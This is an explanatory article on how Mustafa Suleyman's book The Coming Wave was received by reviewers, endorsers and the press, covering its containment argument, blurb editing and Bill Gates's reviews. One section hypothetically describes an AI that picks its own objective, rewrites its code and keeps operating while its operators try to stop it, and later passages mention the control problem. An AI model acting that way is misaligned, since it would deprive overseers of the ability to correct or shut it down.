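# How Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave was received by reviewers, policymakers and AI safety researchers

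## The book, its author and its argument

*The Coming Wave* is a popular non-fiction book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living organisms. Mustafa Suleyman, a British technology entrepreneur, published it in September 2023 with the writer Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman argues that these technologies will spread very widely, that their spread could end in catastrophe, and that societies must find a way to contain them even though history gives little reason to think they can. The book became a bestseller in Britain and the United States. It drew responses from newspapers, military and policy journals, politicians, and people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

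### Suleyman, Bhaskar and the editions

Suleyman was building the technology he warned about when he wrote the book. His career began outside technology, as Rob Wiblin recounted in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released the week the book was published. Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, then worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and Suleyman ran its applied work until 2019, when he took a policy job at Google.

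He left Google in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and he was running that company when the book appeared. Inflection had taken in more than a billion dollars of investment, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, and offered a chatbot called Pi that it meant as a personal companion and assistant. (He moved to Microsoft in 2024, to head its consumer AI business.)

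Bhaskar's share of the writing is harder to determine. He is a writer and publisher with earlier books on publishing, curation and the future of ideas. The title page lists him after the word "with", but he and Suleyman share the copyright. Wiblin called him a co-author, while Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), reviewing the book for the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, wrote that Suleyman had his "assistance". The "I" in the book is always Suleyman, who tells stories from his own career, and reviewers have generally treated the opinions as his.

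Crown published the American edition on 5 September 2023, according to Random House's page for *The Coming Wave* (2023). The Bodley Head published the British edition on 7 September, according to the bookseller Schweitzer's page for *The Coming Wave* (2023). The two hardbacks had slightly different subtitles, but both ended in "the 21st century's greatest dilemma", with the century written either as a numeral or in words. The paperbacks replaced these subtitles with "AI, Power and Our Future". Vintage issued the British paperback in 2024, and Crown issued the American one on 1 April 2025, which the bookshop Tattered Cover's page for *The Coming Wave* (2025) advertises "with a new afterword". The afterword is about eight pages long. Reviewers in 2023 therefore read the book without the afterword, and before Suleyman worked for Microsoft.

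### The argument in order

The book opens with a short prologue on the promise and peril of the new technologies, which is revealed at its end to have been written by an AI. Suleyman then turns to history. He argues that almost every important technology "gets cheaper and easier to use" and then spreads. He calls this spread a wave when a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, is at its centre. He finds the pattern in ploughs, pottery, photography and aeroplanes, and thinks exceptions are very rare. Rulers and guilds tried to stop the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, while Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and China's Qianlong emperor resisted foreign technology in general. According to P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, which lists examples from the book, none of these attempts held in the long run.

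The spread of a technology matters because its inventors lose control of it. The chapter excerpt that Rowe (2025) published in *From the Page*, a newsletter from Suleyman's American publisher, consists mostly of such cases. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives for mines and railways. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls this the containment problem, the tendency of technologies to spread widely and have effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can predict or control.

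He then turns to the present wave, with AI and synthetic biology at its core and robotics and quantum computing around them. In 2023 he expected that AI would match people at a great many kinds of task by about 2026. Four features, in his account, make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones:

- **Asymmetry:** a few people, or a single faulty system, can affect whole societies, and defence costs far more than attack.
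- **Hyper-evolution:** the technology improves faster than laws and institutions can adapt.
- **Omni-use:** one tool serves countless purposes, so that an AI that searches for medicines can also search for poisons.
- **Autonomy:** systems can increasingly act without a person directing them.

The poison example of asymmetry appears in *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, one reader's online notes on the book. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* (2023) picked out a different example, a single system that controls the self-driving vehicles of an entire territory. The category is broad enough to include both a lone attacker and a central point of failure.

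Suleyman sees no easy way to slow this down, because states compete with one another, companies stand to make enormous sums, and researchers like to publish openly. He expects that if one developer holds back, others will continue.

The political part of Suleyman's argument concerns what he calls the grand bargain between the nation-state and its citizens, who let the state monopolise force and expect in return order, public services, and the benefits of new technology without too many of its harms. He thinks states are already in poor shape, and that the wave will bring new kinds of violence, floods of misinformation, lost jobs and serious accidents. Power would move both up to giant companies and authoritarian governments and down to small groups that can now do what only states could do before. Gardels discussed both shifts in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, an essay for *Noema* magazine,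 and concluded that the "centralized giants" and the "distributed tribes" both need checks. The difficulty for Suleyman is that the technology weakens the institution best placed to contain it.

These arguments lead to what Suleyman calls the dilemma. If societies let the technology spread freely, someone may eventually use it to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If governments try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, they create a surveillance dystopia. He doesn't think giving up the technology would solve the problem either. He expects no state or company to do so alone, and he argues that societies that stop developing technology lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. He also thinks the world needs what AI and biotechnology could provide, from clean energy to medical treatments.

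The remaining option is the narrow path, Suleyman's term for a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. In a passage that the P2P Foundation quotes, he concedes that limiting the spread of dangerous technology "means real censorship", possibly across borders, and admits he is not always sure where the balance lies.

Mitcham and Fuchs trace the book's argument through three chapter titles: "Containment Is Not Possible", "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". By "must", Suleyman means that containment is necessary, not that it will happen, and he writes in the first chapter that nobody yet has a plan that would work. A reader can therefore accept his history without accepting his remedy, or the reverse.

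### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman argues that well-informed people have done so little because of "pessimism aversion", his name for the tendency, strongest among elites, to ignore or play down accounts of the future that seem too negative.

He supports it with two stories. A few years after founding DeepMind, he told a room of leading technology executives that AI could destroy privacy, spread misinformation and put large numbers of people out of work. His last slide showed the angry townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches. The executives answered that new jobs would appear, as they always had, and moved on to the next item. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor described the falling price of machines that print DNA and said that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. The audience grew uncomfortable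 and objected, then went to dinner. Suleyman went with them, and he says he was stuck in the same habit for too long.

The stories are thin evidence. They are one man's memories of two occasions, and people may dismiss a dark forecast either because it makes them uncomfortable or because it is weak. Suleyman does acknowledge that a sceptic might say that change is more gradual than he thinks, that this is another round of hype, or that institutions cope better than he allows. He also says he would like nothing more than to be proved wrong. But the term puts critics in an awkward position, because a reviewer who finds the book overwrought is doing what Suleyman says people in secure positions do.

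### Containment and alignment, misuse and autonomy

Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment in the glossary of *The Coming Wave* as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". According to the excerpt in Rowe's newsletter, this applies "at any stage of their development or deployment" and sometimes means preventing a technology from spreading in the first place. Suleyman has in mind an interlocking set of technical, social and legal controls.

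Alignment, the central term of much AI safety research, is narrower than containment. It means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Containment is about people's control over a technology, whether that technology is a DNA printer or a chatbot.

Alignment and containment can exist separately. An AI that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned with its user but not contained. If an AI develops aims its makers never wanted, and they detect this in the laboratory and switch it off, it is misaligned but contained. The two overlap in practice, because it is easier to keep control of a system that does not resist, and technical safety work is the first of Suleyman's ten steps.

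A second distinction, between misuse and autonomy, recurs in the debate about the book. Suleyman drew it most plainly in his interview with Wiblin. Misuse is harm by people who use an AI system for bad ends, as when a would-be poisoner asks a chatbot to coach him through making a chemical weapon. The chatbot needs no aims of its own for the harm to follow. Autonomy is the capacity of an AI system to act without human direction. In the strong sense, it includes setting goals. An AI that picks its own objective, rewrites its own code to pursue it better, and carries on while its operators try to stop it would be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well.

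Suleyman told Wiblin that misuse was the problem for the next few years and that the dangerous kind of autonomy was about a decade away. He said he meant "medium term", too far off to predict whether it would be eight, ten or twelve years.

Suleyman lists autonomy among the four features, but he uses the word more broadly than AI safety researchers usually do. A self-driving car is autonomous in his sense, while researchers who worry about autonomy usually mean systems that act against human wishes. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the book treats autonomy as a main theme or neglects it, without any of them having misread it.

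### The ten steps

The last full chapter sets out a programme. Suleyman arranges it from the inside outwards, beginning with computer code and DNA and ending with treaties and public opinion. The steps are:

1. **Technical safety:** governments and companies fund a large programme of concrete measures to reduce harm and keep control, including a reliable off switch.
2. **Audits:** outsiders test powerful systems and inspect how companies build them.
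3. **Choke points:** governments use bottlenecks, such as the supply of advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. **Makers:** critics of the technology help to build it, and developers put controls in from the start.
5. **Businesses:** companies adopt structures that tie profit to a public purpose.
6. **Government:** states learn to build technology themselves, license the most advanced systems and soften the damage.
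7. **Alliances:** countries agree on treaties and bring their laws into line.
8. **Culture:** engineers share their failures openly so that others can learn from them.
9. **Movements:** the public presses for all of this and holds those responsible to account.
10. **Coherence:** the other nine measures reinforce one another instead of competing.

### Evidence about the reception

Newspaper and magazine reviews reached a wide public soon after publication. They are good evidence of how the book struck intelligent general readers, but not of whether its forecasts are sound, since few reviewers have the time or training to test a claim about what AI will do in ten years.

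Endorsements come from famous people, but a publisher chooses which lines to print and where to cut them, and even the wording can change. Suleyman and Bhaskar's own site for *The Coming Wave* quotes the *Guardian* as calling the book "a heartfelt and candid exploration of what the future may hold for us". The paperback credits the *Observer*, then the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, with "Heartfelt and candid", followed after a gap by "a serious exploration of what the future might hold for us all". Either two reviewers wrote almost the same sentence or somebody edited one. Prizes and sales are firmer facts, but they measure attention more than agreement.

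Reviews in policy, military and academic journals tend to argue at greater length, and the reviewers often know a relevant field well. But there are few such reviews, and specialists usually focus on what matters to their own field. Government records can show that someone in public life mentioned the book in a hearing or a speech, but not that it changed any decision.

The text of the book can settle whether a critic has described it fairly, and it is the only way to check a complaint that Suleyman left something out. It doesn't show what readers took from the book. His exchanges with people who work on AI safety are unusually direct evidence of that, because the questioners put their objections to him in person and he had to answer. But these exchanges are few and short (Wiblin, whose listeners had sent in questions, got one hour), and the questioners come from a small community with strong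 prior views on the points in dispute.

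## Reviews in newspapers and magazines

Most reviewers liked *The Coming Wave*, usually because Suleyman knows the AI industry from the inside and can explain it to people who don't. Their doubts were mostly about his remedy. Two reviewers, Scott Shapiro in the *Guardian* and Andrew Gregory in *HackSpace* (a British magazine for people who build their own electronics), also questioned the warning itself.

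### The trade press

Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews are American trade magazines that help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Publishers Weekly ran its review on 14 July 2023, more than seven weeks before the book came out. The reviewer called the book a "shrewd debut" and a "sober take", with one complaint, that Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements "can come across as self-serving". Those achievements included an algorithm that taught itself simple computer games and a program that predicted the structure of proteins. The complaint is about how Suleyman tells his company's history, which is a much milder charge than saying he raises the alarm because it is good for business.

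Kirkus gave the book a star, its mark of special merit. The reviewer finds it odd that the head of an AI company should write about the dangers of AI, but counts this in Suleyman's favour because, as an expert, he "knows enough to be fearful". That is a fair reason to listen to him on what AI systems will soon be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust the rest of the book. Much of its case rests on biology, the history of technology and how states work, and running an AI company doesn't make anyone an authority on those.

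Kirkus's reviewer also had doubts about the remedy, despite giving the book a star. The reviewer mentioned the choke points in the supply of chips and cloud computing, and cited biomedical researchers' rules for genetic experiments as a possible model. The reviewer saw a culture of caution among AI developers as the most important step, but thought any of these proposals "would be extremely difficult to implement", and noted that Suleyman admits as much.

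*Publishers Weekly* and *Kirkus* both simplified Suleyman's argument. *Publishers Weekly* took regulation to be his key to avoiding dystopia, though laws and licences are only part of his ten steps. Andrew Hill, a *Financial Times* journalist, came closer when he told the book-recommendation site Five Books that, for Suleyman, the problem "can't be regulated away", because no single regulator can do enough. *Kirkus* wrote that Suleyman thinks the harms of AI outweigh its benefits, which leaves out half of the dilemma, since he also expects disaster if societies go without the technology.

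### Praise in the national press

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, reviewed the book for the *Washington Post* on the day it came out in America. In *We can't stop AI, but here's how we might shape its effects*, Giansiracusa (2023) found it "unusually thoughtful, expansive, historically rooted and engagingly written". In its notice of the review, the university highlighted one of the book's more important claims, that people need to think about how new technologies empower each other. For example, an AI system that can search for molecules makes a moderately skilled biologist more capable, so someone who assesses AI and biotechnology separately may underestimate their combined effect.

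Other reviewers recommended the book chiefly as an introduction. The *Financial Times* reviewer thought it "a good place to start" for anyone confused by the furore about AI, and the *i Paper*'s reviewer called Suleyman "the perfect guide" to an overwhelming subject. Chartres (2024), the former Bishop of London, wrote in the *Church Times* that people who wanted the excitement explained clearly "could not do better". The *New York Times* reviewer described a "sweeping look" at the future by someone "intimately familiar" with the companies and personalities involved. This praise does not commit the reviewers to Suleyman's conclusion about whether anyone can contain AI.

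A few reviewers endorsed the argument. The *New Statesman*'s reviewer found it "convincing" and wanted politicians to listen to people like Suleyman. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for Bloomberg, called the book "dazzling" and "brilliant". He thought his readers had already had plenty of hype and doom-mongering about AI, but that this was the book they must not miss.

*Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins*, Paul Taylor's review in the London Review of Books, was more measured. Taylor thought Suleyman had made a "plausible case" that AI would greatly speed up technological progress, that the risks were very significant, and that present-day politics was poorly equipped to handle them. He also read the book as partly an argument for states to constrain the power of AI companies, and he set this against the libertarian views of earlier Silicon Valley leaders, with whom Suleyman has contrasted himself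 in interviews. "Plausible" seems about the right word for a reviewer to have used responsibly in 2023 about a forecast covering the next decade.

The warmest review, *AI where's the control key* in India's Deccan Herald, praised a clear, "seamlessly compassionate" account of "the most consequential issues of our times". The wording is close to advance praise on the book's website, where the technology executive Qi Lu calls the book a "compassionate" framing of "the most consequential issue of our times". The review and another endorsement on the website also both refer to containing "uncontainable technologies". The overlap may be chance, but publishers routinely send such lines to the press, and a review that repeats them is weak evidence of an independent opinion. The review also went well beyond Suleyman by describing bioengineered pandemics as if they had already begun.

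### Shapiro's objections

Scott Shapiro teaches law and philosophy at Yale and has written a history of computer hacking. In his *Guardian* review of 8 September 2023, he compared Suleyman with George Kennan, the American diplomat who warned Washington in a February 1946 cable from Moscow that the Soviet Union was bound to try to expand and that the United States had to resist it. This policy of resistance became known as containment and shaped American strategy for about forty years. Shapiro read *The Coming Wave* as the same kind of warning, but about technology instead of the Soviet Union.

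He noticed the main flaw in the comparison himself, which is that people adopt AI and biotechnology gladly and without being forced, because they hope for wealth and cures. Kennan also had a single adversary, whose government America could deter, and he expected patient resistance to eventually soften Soviet power or break it up. Technology has no government, and Suleyman names no point after which containment could stop.

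The parallel holds only for the method, a long effort with many instruments and no decisive battle. Suleyman evidently found that useful, since four months after the review he set out in *Containment for AI* (2024) to adapt the Cold War strategy to "a new threat". The risks he lists at the start are disinformation, lost jobs and "bad actors" who use the technology to sow havoc.

Shapiro thought Suleyman was at his best on the promise and dangers of the new technologies, particularly the prospect of a home-made pathogen that kills a billion people. As Shapiro understood him, Suleyman worries that merely clever AI will give people far more power to act before their institutions are ready. Shapiro told readers that the book is not about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, which is a separate worry.

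Shapiro first questioned the pace of change that Suleyman predicted. AI research has been through several "winters", when results disappointed and funding dried up, and Shapiro thought Suleyman had ignored the chance of another, which would give societies time to adapt. The objection was sensible in 2023, but no winter came in the three years after the review, and progress sped up. Suleyman's claim that the technology advances faster than the institutions around it looks stronger now than when the book came out.

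Shapiro also expected ordinary legal and cultural resistance to slow the most disturbing uses of the technology, and this has held up better than his previous doubt. His main example was the Chinese scientist who was condemned worldwide and then imprisoned after announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He also pointed to the European Union's plans to prohibit some uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public places. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, although the final law still lets police use live facial recognition in some cases.

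These cases show that societies can restrain a practice when the people who engage in it want careers and recognition. A scientist who announces his results at a conference cares what other scientists think, but somebody who wants to release a pathogen doesn't, and imprisoning him afterwards won't undo the harm. So the objection is a good response to Suleyman's more general fears about tinkering with human genes, but a weak one to the catastrophe he fears most.

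The proposals at the end of the book did not reassure Shapiro. Suleyman wants AI companies to spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety, and Shapiro asked why they would do that while racing to bring products to market. He also asked how anyone would enforce a treaty against proliferation. He argued that a ban on AI in political advertising would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech, and he was uneasy about Suleyman's concession about censorship.

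The question about enforcement is the hardest to answer, because the competition between states that Suleyman describes would give them reason to cheat. A government that licenses advanced AI could make safety spending a condition of the licence, which partly answers the question about budgets. The constitutional point applies only to the United States. Britain already bans political advertising on television. The complaint about censorship is fair, because Suleyman says that safety will involve censorship without saying who would censor what.

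The last group of doubts concerned priorities. Suleyman concedes that his worst scenarios are improbable, and Shapiro thought it strange to demand such costly measures against them while climate change was already happening. He thought carbon most needed containing. This is the weakest part of the review, because people reasonably pay to avoid unlikely disasters if they are bad enough, and a society can work on two problems at once. Readers need some idea of how unlikely the disaster is, and neither man gave one.

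Shapiro did, however, catch an inconsistency in Suleyman's hope that AI will help to solve climate change. If it can do that, Shapiro asked, why shouldn't it solve the containment problem too? On that reasoning, we could ignore the ten steps, wait a few years and ask a later version of ChatGPT what to do. This fails as a serious proposal, because societies would be relying on the technology they were trying to control, and the answer would come too late to prevent any harm done in the meantime. But Shapiro's question does show how easily Suleyman assumes that AI can overcome the politics of climate change, which, as with containment, depend on states that would rather leave the burden to others.

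### Bans and regulation

Gregory, in *The Coming Wave book review*, gave the book seven out of ten and called it "passionate and articulate, and ultimately unconvincing". His best argument was that Suleyman changes the meaning of "containment" without acknowledging it. In the opening chapter, Gregory wrote, the word means the complete removal of a technology, which Suleyman says almost never works. By the last chapter it means something much closer to regulation, which Suleyman recommends. Gregory argued that containment in this second sense has worked many times, since rules reduce the damage done by guns, cars, chemical weapons and electrical wiring, as they once did for swords and crossbows.

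In Suleyman's defence, his glossary definition of containment covers both bans and regulation, and it stays the same while he moves between the two. Many of the historical failures he describes are attempts to stop a technology outright, such as the resistance to the printing press, while most of his ten steps resemble ordinary regulation. Gregory was right to press the point, because the failure of bans is poor evidence that licensing and inspection will fail.

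Gregory writes that regulation has historically been "imperfect, frustratingly slow, but often ultimately effective", but that doesn't mean it will be enough here. Society can live with imperfect rules on cars because each failure kills a few people, and the rules improve as accidents accumulate. Suleyman's asymmetry argument is that a single failure with an engineered pathogen could kill millions. If he is right, a system that learns from its accidents is the wrong model. Gregory wasn't persuaded that the new technologies are so different. He observed that people have felt on the brink of technological ruin for about five hundred years and have so far always adapted. That is some comfort, but not much, because people can only look back on such a record if they have survived.

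Gregory, who receives many press releases from technology companies, also thought Suleyman had recycled several years' worth of them. He found the material on biology vague, "like an afterthought", though others had nearly the opposite reaction to the links between AI and biotechnology. He wanted more on unemployment, too. If AI replaces call-centre workers in a region that depends on call centres, he wrote, containing advanced AI will not help them. The harm would come from a product that works as its makers intended, and Suleyman presents containment mostly as a plan for preventing catastrophes.

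Politics may move too slowly even for regulation. The reviewer in Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* cited *Financial Times* columnist Simon Kuper's view that democracies deal with problems in four stages. At first only a few experts see the problem. Then comes an ignorant public debate, then a long period in which the public learns, and finally a well-informed majority agrees on what to do. The reviewer added that even this agreement doesn't guarantee action. On this view, Suleyman's book could fully succeed in educating the public and still come too late.

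### From the review to the cover

Publishers cut reviews down to a line or two, and the excerpt from Kirkus on the book's website omits the reviewer's reservation about whether Suleyman's proposals would work. The website quotes the reviewer as writing that Suleyman "states his case with clarity and authority", that the result is "a worrying, provocative book", and that his is a voice nobody can ignore. All of these words are in the review, but the sentence about clarity and authority begins there with "Nonetheless", because the sentence before it is about how difficult the proposals would be to implement. The website leaves out both that sentence and the word "Nonetheless". Kirkus's reviewer did admire the book, but the omitted reservation is the most useful part of the review for someone deciding whether to accept Suleyman's argument.

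The *Economist*'s praise is more troubling because the paperback quotes it without disclosing the paper's tie to Suleyman. The British paperback lists the *Economist* among the publications that chose the book as one of the best of the year, and quotes its praise for a "cogent look" at technology's potential and at "the risks of misuse and surveillance". The quotation comes from a single sentence in a year-end list. The websites inscola and iKeepReading (2024), in *The Economist Books of the Year, 2023*, both reproduce the entry, including the editors' disclosure that Suleyman sits on the board of the paper's parent company. Buyers can't tell this from the quotation on the paperback.

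Smaller changes can also mislead. The website attributes the Bloomberg praise to Niall Ferguson, but the paperback credits only "Bloomberg", which makes one columnist's enthusiasm look like the verdict of a news organisation. The paperback's line from *Prospect*, which places the book "among the most insightful" on AI, comes from a brief recommendation in the magazine's list of the year's books about ideas (Prospect, 2023). The website does not quote Publishers Weekly, whose reviewer used the word "self-serving".

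The quotation "heartfelt and candid" has the most confusing attribution. The website attributes it to the *Guardian*, but the British paperback attributes it to the *Observer*. The American publisher also names the *Guardian* and prints a longer version, in which the reviewer recalls the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's maxim "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will" and credits Suleyman with both. None of this comes from Shapiro's review, and it would be hard to reconcile with that review.

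All three versions most likely come from one article in the *Observer*. The *Guardian* and the *Observer* had the same owner in 2023, and the *Observer*'s articles appeared on the *Guardian*'s website, so someone preparing American publicity from the web page would see the *Guardian*'s name at the top. A British publisher would know that they were separate newspapers with their own reviewers, and would credit the article more carefully. This explains the different names but not the small differences in wording, which somebody must have introduced unless the article contained both phrases.

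The mistaken credit would lead an American reader to conclude that the *Guardian*'s reviewer had been won over, when the paper's full review was among the most sceptical. The British paperback carries a separate line from the *Guardian*, which calls the book "genuinely mind-boggling" and describes "ineluctable forces" that will soon transform politics and society. That line may come from the paper's choice of the best books of the year. It doesn't represent the view of Shapiro, who had argued that laws and public disapproval could slow those forces.

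### Misalignment in the reviews

Reviewers mostly described *The Coming Wave* as a book about what people will do with AI. Kirkus's reviewer mentioned disruption of the financial markets, floods of disinformation and a virus made by a disgruntled individual, all of which a person could cause. The *Economist*'s editors named misuse and surveillance. Publishers Weekly's reviewer came closer to misalignment, mentioning that the new systems can act relatively autonomously and that Suleyman wants a "bulletproof off switch", but didn't say why a switch might need to be bulletproof. Trade reviews are only a couple of hundred words long, which leaves little room to explain.

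Shapiro and Gregory had more space, but came away with opposite impressions of the book's subject. Shapiro said it was not superintelligence. Gregory complained that Suleyman never quite says what the problem is, and decided it was probably that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would become more intelligent than people. Two careful readers would probably not have disagreed so much if Suleyman had stated the problem plainly at the start. Neither reviewer discussed how an AI system might come to have aims its developers did not want, or what researchers were doing to prevent it.

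| Review | Praised | Doubted | Discussed misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Shrewdness, sober tone | Self-serving account of DeepMind | No; mentioned autonomy and an off switch |
| Kirkus | Clarity, authority, inside knowledge | Whether anyone could carry out the proposals | No |
| Shapiro, *Guardian* | Vivid account of promise and danger | Pace of change, likelihood of disaster, the proposals | Only to set superintelligence aside |
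| Gregory, *HackSpace* | Passion, articulacy | The historical case, the shifting use of "containment" | No; mentioned AI more intelligent than people |
| *Economist*, year-end list | A cogent overview | Nothing | No |

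## Endorsements, prizes and sales

*The Coming Wave*'s website carries praise from 31 named people, not counting Niall Ferguson, whose line comes from his Bloomberg review. This is how they divide by the work each is best known for:

| Occupation | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Security, foreign policy and law | 7 | Graham Allison, Ian Bremmer, Jack Goldsmith, Jason Matheny, Martha Minow, Meghan O'Sullivan, Bruce Schneier |
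| Economics and other social science | 6 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Kahneman, Andrew McAfee, Geoff Mulgan, Nouriel Roubini, Jeffrey Sachs |
| Former politicians and a UN official | 5 | Ehud Barak, Al Gore, Angela Kane, David Miliband, Kevin Rudd |
| Technology executives | 4 | Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman, Qi Lu, Eric Schmidt |
| Writers, historians and broadcasters | 4 | Anne Applebaum, Alain de Botton, Stephen Fry, Yuval Noah Harari |
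| AI research | 2 | Fei-Fei Li, Stuart Russell |
| Biology | 2 | Kevin Esvelt, Eric Lander |
| Campaigning about technology | 1 | Tristan Harris |

A few people fit more than one row. Matheny runs RAND, a think tank that advises the American government, and was an assistant director of national intelligence. Lander was a White House science adviser. Including these two, seven of the 31 are listed with a former government or United Nations post.

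The list of endorsements looks designed to impress people who govern or advise governments. Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, calls the book "a masterclass for policymakers". Matheny recommends it to policymakers and security experts, and Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, stresses what governments must do now. Only four of the 31 endorsers do research in AI or biology, the book's two central technologies. Only two work on AI, which suggests that persuading AI researchers was not the main aim.

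The British paperback is aimed at a broader audience. Its cover quotes Harari, Gates, Fry and Rory Stewart, a former politician who co-hosts a popular politics podcast and is not quoted on the website. The praise pages inside omit both former prime ministers, Barak and Rudd.

Few of the endorsers say whether Suleyman is right. Most call the book important or essential, and eleven base their praise at least partly on his standing in the technology industry. Schneier, a security expert, calls him "the ultimate insider". De Botton, a philosopher with no special knowledge of AI or biology, endorses the forecasts most sweepingly, crediting the book with explaining that "yes, this will all be true". Only occasionally do endorsers mention that AI might escape human control. Sachs, for example, asks whether people can control the new technologies "before they control us".

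### Gates's endorsement and review

Gates has done more than any other endorser to publicise the book. His first endorsement, in 2023, was three sentences long. He wrote that AI would change how people work, learn and get health care, that this was exciting but called for thought, and that the book "serves as an excellent guide for navigating unprecedented times". The publishers have since shortened and slightly altered it. The British paperback has "our unprecedented times", and its cover quotes only the word "Excellent". In the original, Gates did not say that he shared Suleyman's view that AI could end in catastrophe.

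He probably didn't hold that view in 2023. That July, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity (Fortune, 2023). He compared language models to cars and nuclear weapons, which had also frightened the public.

Gates endorsed *The Coming Wave* more fully on 4 December 2024, when he included it among the four books on his holiday reading list. He told readers who wanted to understand the rise of AI that it was the best book to read (Hetzner, 2024, *Bill Gates wants to help ‘make sense of the world around you’*).

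Gates went further in his review, *My favorite book on AI* (2024), published the same day. He wrote that for the past year he had recommended *The Coming Wave* more than any other book on AI "to heads of state, business leaders, and anyone else who asks". He thought Suleyman was probably better qualified than anyone else to write it. For Gates, the book stood out because it treats AI as one part of a larger convergence with gene editing, DNA synthesis and other biotechnology, whereas most coverage had concentrated on AI.

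Gates then named the three risks that he usually raises in conversations about AI:

1. **Economic disruption:** AI could change or replace work in most industries, including office jobs that had been safe from automation.
2. **The control problem:** it may be hard to keep AI systems aligned with human values and interests as they become more advanced.
3. **Bad actors:** people with access to AI become more capable of cyber-attacks and of making biological weapons.

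Newspaper reviewers had mostly left out the second risk, and Gates gave it a single sentence before moving on to bad actors. He said the risk from bad actors led to the book's central question, containment. Under Suleyman's wider definition, an AI system that its developers cannot switch off would be a failure of containment even if no criminal ever used it.

Gates also thought that solving containment first would create the stability and trust needed to deal with everything else. If containment means keeping AI away from bad actors, it is doubtful that it should come first, because restricting who can use a system does not make it safe when the remaining users run it.

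Gates differed from Suleyman on two other points. He wrote that the development of AI and biotechnology is "nearly impossible to detect or monitor". If that were true, several of Suleyman's ten steps would be close to useless, because auditors and licensing authorities can't inspect what they can't find. Gates's description is reasonable for a small biology laboratory, or for someone running a copied AI model on their own machines, but poor for companies building the most advanced models. Inflection, Suleyman's company at the time of the book, announced in a press release that it was assembling a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips.

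Gates and Suleyman also differ on delay. Gates said he agreed in theory with Harari, his fellow endorser, who has argued that people should learn to trust one another before they develop advanced AI. Gates said that if he had a magic button that would slow everything down for 30 or 40 years, he "might press it". Suleyman wants to use choke points to buy time, but he also thinks societies that stop developing technology tend to collapse, a view that would be hard to reconcile with a generation-long pause. The disagreement has little practical effect, since both men think no such button exists. Gates called the advance of the technology "essentially unstoppable" because countries, companies and individuals all compete to be first.

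Gates called the book's agenda suitably ambitious and thought it unfair to complain that Suleyman had not solved the problem single-handedly. But he conceded that readers might finish the list of recommendations and wonder whether anyone could carry them out in time. *Kirkus*'s reviewer had a similar doubt. Gates added that he had always been an optimist and that the book hadn't changed that.

By August 2026 Gates was much gloomier. In an interview about a new essay, he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). He had moved from talking about a magic button to something closer to a policy, writing that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, although he didn't expect one. He also wanted an international body with some of the features of nuclear inspection.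 This proposal is closer to Suleyman's programme than anything in the 2024 review, but it assumes that AI development would leave evidence inspectors could detect.

Gates's three main risks had changed too. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, listed them as lost jobs, empowered criminals, and harm to children who grow up with AI companions. The control problem was no longer one of the three, but Gates told Axios that it was among the dangers now "flashing either yellow or red".

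Advances in AI are a simpler explanation for this change than the book's influence, and they fit the dates better. Gates endorsed the book in 2023, around the time he was playing down the worst fears, and he was still professing optimism when he reviewed it at length more than a year later. AI systems became far more capable between that review and the essay.

### How the news repeated it

Gates's review reached many more people through the press than through his blog, and journalists chose different parts of it. In January 2025, CNBC Make It (2025), the careers and money site of an American business broadcaster, reported that Gates thought everyone should read his favourite book on AI. It said the book predicts that AI will change most jobs, in nearly every industry, within five years.

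The article gives a narrow account of both the book and the review, with no mention of engineered pathogens, the control problem or containment. It concentrates on Suleyman's claim that AI tools will help workers only for a time and are "fundamentally labor replacing", and on a McKinsey estimate he cites that about half of all work activities will become automated, starting as soon as 2030. The five years in the opening sentence therefore refer to the earliest date at which that process might begin. The article advises readers to learn to work with AI, perhaps by taking an online course, and ends with an advertisement for CNBC's own course.

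BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* was much fuller and told readers more about the book than the business broadcaster did. The men's lifestyle site quoted all three risks, including the control problem, and most of what Gates had said about containment.

On 26 January 2025, a columnist in Bangladesh's The Financial Express urged business leaders and governments to act on Suleyman's message and warned that anyone who ignored the wave risked "being swept away", an image from the last sentence of Gates's recommendation. Later, TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution* dated the endorsement itself to January 2025, which was when the news coverage appeared. Most of the coverage came from one blog post, though readers who saw the story several times might reasonably have thought that Gates kept returning to the book.

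The publishers also used Gates's review to promote the book. Penguin advertises it in Britain as one of his holiday choices, and the American publisher's description of the paperback quotes him calling it "my favorite book on AI".

### The endorsers' ties to Suleyman

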